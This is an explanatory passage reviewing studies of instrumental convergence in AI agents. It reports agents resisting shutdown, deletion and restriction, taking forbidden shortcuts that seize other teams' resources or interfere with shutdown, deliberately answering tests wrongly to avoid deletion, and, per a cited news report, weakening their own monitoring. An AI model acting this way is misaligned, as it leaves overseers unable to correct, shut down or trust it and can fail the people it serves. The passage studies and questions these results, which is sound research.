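Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, gave this test to one small model at 16 points in its training. After the model had learned from example answers, it showed the behaviour in 19 of the 76 tasks. The developers then trained it to give answers that people or other judges prefer, and afterwards rewarded it for correct answers to problems in areas such as maths and coding. Early in that last stage the number rose to 35, but by the end it had fallen to nine.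 In a larger model from the same family, the rate also fell overall, from about 36% of tasks to 22%.

So training a model to succeed doesn't steadily make it more concerned with its own security. This makes sense if the problems are short, because staying switched on or gathering resources doesn't help a model solve a maths problem. Training on projects that last for weeks could have a different effect.

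The numbers are not very reliable. A second judge agreed with the first in 69% of cases overall but only 55% at the peak, which is little better than a coin toss. The test also cut answers off at a fixed length, so if the model had learned to reason for longer, its answer may sometimes have ended before it described its plan. The model also only had to write about what it would do. One task's prompt included a warning that a boss who cared only about results might replace the agent, followed by a request for a progress report, which comes close to inviting the model to lie.

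In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) tried to avoid such hints. They gave ten models seven realistic office jobs on a computer, each with an official procedure and a shortcut that the rules usually forbade. Some shortcuts involved taking another team's resources or interfering with a planned shutdown. The models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1%. Two of Google's Gemini models accounted for two thirds of these cases, and three of the seven jobs accounted for 85%.

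Making the official procedure impossible to complete raised the rate at which models took the shortcut by 15.7 percentage points, while telling them that success was critical had no comparable effect. The shortcut's usefulness therefore mattered more than how high the stakes were said to be. This fits instrumental reasoning better than imitation, though it also fits a habit of finishing tasks. But it doesn't fit a drive common to all agents, because most models hardly ever took the shortcut, and few tasks led them to take it.

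Agents protected themselves much more often in *SurvAIval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026). *SurvAIval* tested 15 models in 142 scenarios where a simulated person gives an agent a decision about itself, such as whether to shut down or give up access to something. The agents tried to prevent, delay or reverse the change in 26.4% of 6,944 runs. The rate ranged from 4% for Gemini 4 Argon to 64% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. In 70% of these cases, the person didn't get the outcome they needed.

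Part of the difference from the 5.1% figure comes from the situations Zhang and colleagues chose and what they counted. They built their scenarios around pressures that might encourage self-preservation, such as permanent deletion with nobody checking. They counted an agent as preserving itself if it protested before complying, or handed the decision back to the person who delegated it. Claude Haiku 5.5 was counted as preserving itself in 61% of cases, but in 43% of those it handed the decision back, which many people would consider good behaviour.

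The comparisons between conditions are more informative than the overall rate. When the work was less likely to fail without the agent, the share of runs in which agents resisted and cited their task roughly halved, from 12% to about 6%. An instrumental reason should weaken in this way, just as the bell-ringer no longer needs to stay safe to get the bell rung if the verger is on his way up to ring it.

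In another comparison, a person asked a coding agent to uninstall itself and delete its memory. Agents resisted in 10% of runs, but in 54% when the memory also held a free clinic's only copy of some notes. They seem to have tried to stay installed as a means of protecting the notes.

Some agents also seem to respond to a threat to themselves when surviving isn't obviously useful for their job. Agents taking a knowledge test gave wrong answers on purpose in 24% of runs when a high score would lead to their deletion and replacement, but in only 5% when the score had no such consequence. Restricting agents instead of deleting them reduced the share of runs in which they resisted and cited their own fate, from 10% to 3%, but didn't change the share in which they resisted and cited the task.

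Imitation could explain why the models protect themselves. Zhang and colleagues saved the reasoning of three models, and two of these called almost every scenario a test but still protected themselves. Zhang and colleagues conclude that knowing about the test is unlikely to be the main cause of the behavior. But a model playing the part of a threatened machine might also keep protecting itself after noticing that the threat wasn't real.

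Some apparent self-preservation is unrelated to an agent's own survival. Agents resisted a cost cut in 64% of runs when it would have removed an ordinary tool, compared with 51% when it would have removed the agents themselves.

Behaviour outside experiments can be equally hard to explain. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that in October 2026 OpenAI described two cases in which its agents had weakened their own monitoring, and said it had no "satisfying explanation".

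### What behaviour can't settle

Experiments like these are evidence about whether AI systems will pursue knowledge and security, but they can't settle whether agency itself requires either, because we can interpret each result in more than one way.

A philosopher who thinks that every agent must seek knowledge could accept that language models explore too little and reply that they aren't full agents. On Smith's view, they could be agents that fall short of the ideal. If a model strongly resisted being switched off, that wouldn't help this philosopher much either, because a model can resist without aiming to stay on, just as an actor can beg for his life on stage without being afraid of dying.

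Today's models get much of their knowledge and security from people. Developers collect the text they learn from, and companies guard the buildings they run in. An agent that doesn't seek what others already provide may still need it, and might seek it if they stopped providing it.

Whether an AI system has an aim or only acts as if it did may matter less to the people who run it. Zhang and colleagues point out that an agent that only plays a character with a survival instinct can still do harm once it has tools. But the right response depends on why the agent acts as it does. Clearer instructions may be enough if it misunderstood its orders, but if it is protecting a clinic's notes, somebody needs to copy them.
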